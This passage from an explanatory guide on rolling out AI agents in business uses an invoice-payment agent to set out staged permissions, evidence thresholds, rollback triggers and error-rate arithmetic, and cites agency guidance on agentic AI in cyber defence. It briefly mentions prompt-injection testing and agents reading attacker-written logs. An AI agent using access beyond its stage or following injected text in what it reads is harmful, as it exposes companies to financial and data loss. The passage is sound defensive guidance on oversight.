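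A sensible reading is that companies should give agents low-risk, non-sensitive work by default, and anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it. A company can also make a task less sensitive, as the company did when it hid account numbers from the invoice agent. The agencies haven't relaxed their position since May. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was still current when the centre last modified it in September. The NCSC's summary is more encouraging about repetitive, well-understood work, but it also advises companies to "start small", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

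### Three stages for the invoice agent

The company gave the invoice agent permission to create drafts from the start. A staged rollout would have begun with less access, and could later let the agent make small payments by itself:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read invoices and write proposed payments to a file, while the clerk enters every payment herself | A completed audit, 300 proposals that match the clerk's entries, good results on awkward test invoices, and a successful practice shutdown | Any attempt to use access outside its purpose: stop the agent and investigate |
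| Drafts | Create drafts, which the clerk releases | 480 small drafts without an error, at least 27 of 30 planted errors caught by the clerk, and no successful attack in fresh injection tests | A draft for an unknown supplier, a reused purchase-order number, or a new model version: return to read only |
| Small payments | Pay up to £200 to suppliers the company has paid before, up to £1,000 a day in total, and draft the rest | None; the owner reviews each year whether the saving justifies the risk | A payment to the wrong supplier, an unexplained rise in spending, or a new model version: return to drafts |

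After a model change, the agent can return to its former stage once it passes the capability, propensity and injection tests again. After an error, the team also has to find and fix the cause.

The 480 drafts come from comparing the possible saving with the possible loss. Suppose 150 of the 400 monthly invoices are for less than £200, and the clerk spends three minutes on each. Letting the agent pay them would save 7.5 hours a month, or £2,250 a year at £25 an hour, before counting any time spent checking payments afterwards. If every error lost the full £200, the saving would disappear at an error rate of:

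£2,250 ÷ (1,800 payments × £200) ≈ 0.6%

By the same calculation as in the pilot, about 480 drafts without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at that level. That is just over three months of small invoices, though it would take longer if errors tend to come in batches. A company that allowed larger payments would need more evidence, because each error would cost more.

A dishonest supplier could get around the payment limits by sending five bills of £199, so the payment system should also cap each supplier's monthly total. The limits reduce the possible loss, but the last stage would still break Meta's Rule of Two because nobody would approve the small payments. For £2,250 a year, many companies could reasonably leave the agent at the draft stage for good.

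Reducing an agent's access should be easier than expanding it. The head of accounts payable should approve each expansion, but the payment system can withdraw the agent's permission to make payments as soon as a warning sign appears. The six agencies recommend automatic restrictions of this kind. Telling the agent to stop making payments isn't enough if its account can still make them.

### The case for caution and the replies to it

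The case for expanding access slowly rests on three premises:

1. The harm an agent can do grows with its access.
2. It takes time to understand what an agent will do with new access.
3. Some harm can't be undone.

If all three are true, a company that expands access faster than its understanding risks a loss it could have foreseen but can't repair.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a claim about the worst case, because giving an agent access to another system never reduces the most harm it could do. Supporters of faster adoption reply that a ban limits only the access a company knows about. Staff who can't get an approved agent may connect one through their own accounts, where the company hasn't checked what it can reach and can't switch it off.

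Some evidence suggests that people get around inconvenient controls. In Okta's survey, many office workers said they used unapproved tools because approval was slow or difficult. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tiresome permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Neither example compares companies that banned agents with companies that didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown. The risk of workarounds is a good reason to quickly offer staff an approved agent with narrow access, but a poor reason to give that agent broad access.

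Supporters of fast deployment dispute the second premise, arguing that understanding comes from use. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a British pilot in which nine government organisations used AI to look for flaws in their code. In a month they recorded 407 findings, some critical, for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. They also learned two things that would be hard to learn from a vendor's demonstration: the choice of model mattered less than how they used it, and agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them.

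The pilot also supports caution. The teams started with code that was already public, so a leak would have disclosed little. People checked the results, and the organisations plan to extend the work to private code only in a second phase. A company can learn a lot from early use if the agent has little access, but it learns little about how an agent would act if it could pay invoices by watching it read them.

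The reply to the third premise is that delay has costs too. If the invoice agent saves £30,000 a year, a three-month delay costs £7,500. Losing the customer database and its backups would cost £2 million in the earlier example, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that loss by more than:

£7,500 ÷ £2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 267

Before the audit, when the agent could read the folder containing the build-server key, it might well have been worth spending three months finding and closing such paths. The same delay would help much less now that the agent can't reach the database. While irreversible harm is possible, a company has a strong reason to wait, but it can often remove that possibility in days.

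### When defenders need to move faster

Security teams have a stronger case for speed because attacks continue while an audit is under way. In their joint statement *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies expect AI to transform attack and defence within months. They write that attackers already use AI to move faster, and add, "Defenders must do the same." Britain is also planning Cyber Shield, an agent-based national defence system. The NCSC justifies it by saying that attack work that once took weeks can now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

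The third premise also applies to delay, because a missed attack can do irreversible harm. If an agent would have found a flaw before a thief used it, waiting another quarter could let the thief steal the company's customer data.

The June statement recommends five practical actions: reduce exposed systems, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, strengthen access controls and prepare for incidents. A company can start all of these without an agent, and two of them involve cutting access. The statement doesn't call for giving agents broad access. The agencies therefore want companies to improve their defences urgently while limiting what agents are permitted to do, and a company can do both.

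The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests using AI to find unknown devices, rank security updates, scan code, sort alerts and piece together what happened in an incident. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and would require a person's approval for restoring systems or rolling back data. Approving a type of action in advance avoids much of the delay of waiting for a person. For example, an agent could disconnect a suspect laptop at three in the morning, and an administrator could reconnect it at eight if the alarm was false.

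One of the directorate's scenarios fits the May guidance less well. In it, an organisation gives a model "relatively broad permissions" to study its systems, accounts and weaknesses, and the model finds ways an attacker could combine several small flaws. The benefit is plausible, but the task is sensitive even though the model only analyses, because its output would show how to break into the organisation. A company that tries this should isolate the model from outside content and restrict who can read the results.

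Defenders also have to keep the business running, while an attacker can accept an agent that crashes half the machines it touches. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes a security maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A faster agent won't by itself persuade a department to take its booking system offline for an update. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advised starting with lower-risk uses.

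### Which tasks suit each argument

The choice between speed and caution depends mainly on what waiting costs and whether staff can undo a mistake before it does serious harm.

| Task | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the company's own code | Move quickly | Attackers may be looking for the same flaws, and the agent only needs to read |
| Sorting security alerts | Move quickly | Delay helps an intruder, and an analyst can check the agent's conclusions |
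| Disconnecting a suspect laptop | Move quickly, within a preapproved rule | An administrator can reconnect it |
| Drafting supplier payments | Expand in stages | Waiting costs a little each month, and a clerk can catch errors |
| Restoring a live database | Require approval | A bad restoration can overwrite good data |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Require approval outside the agent | Every later payment could go to a criminal |
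| Sending personal data outside the company | Require approval, or prohibit it | Nobody can make disclosed data private again |
| Cancelling bookings in another firm's system | Require approval | The company may be unable to restore them |

Even the quick tasks need limits. An agent that sorts alerts reads logs containing text that attackers wrote, so it shouldn't also be able to close accounts or delete records.

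A company can sometimes make a task safe enough to give to an agent sooner by changing the system around it, as Railway did by delaying deletions. A payment system could hold any change to a supplier's bank details for two days and notify the supplier at the address on file before the change, so that a mistake could be caught before any money moved.
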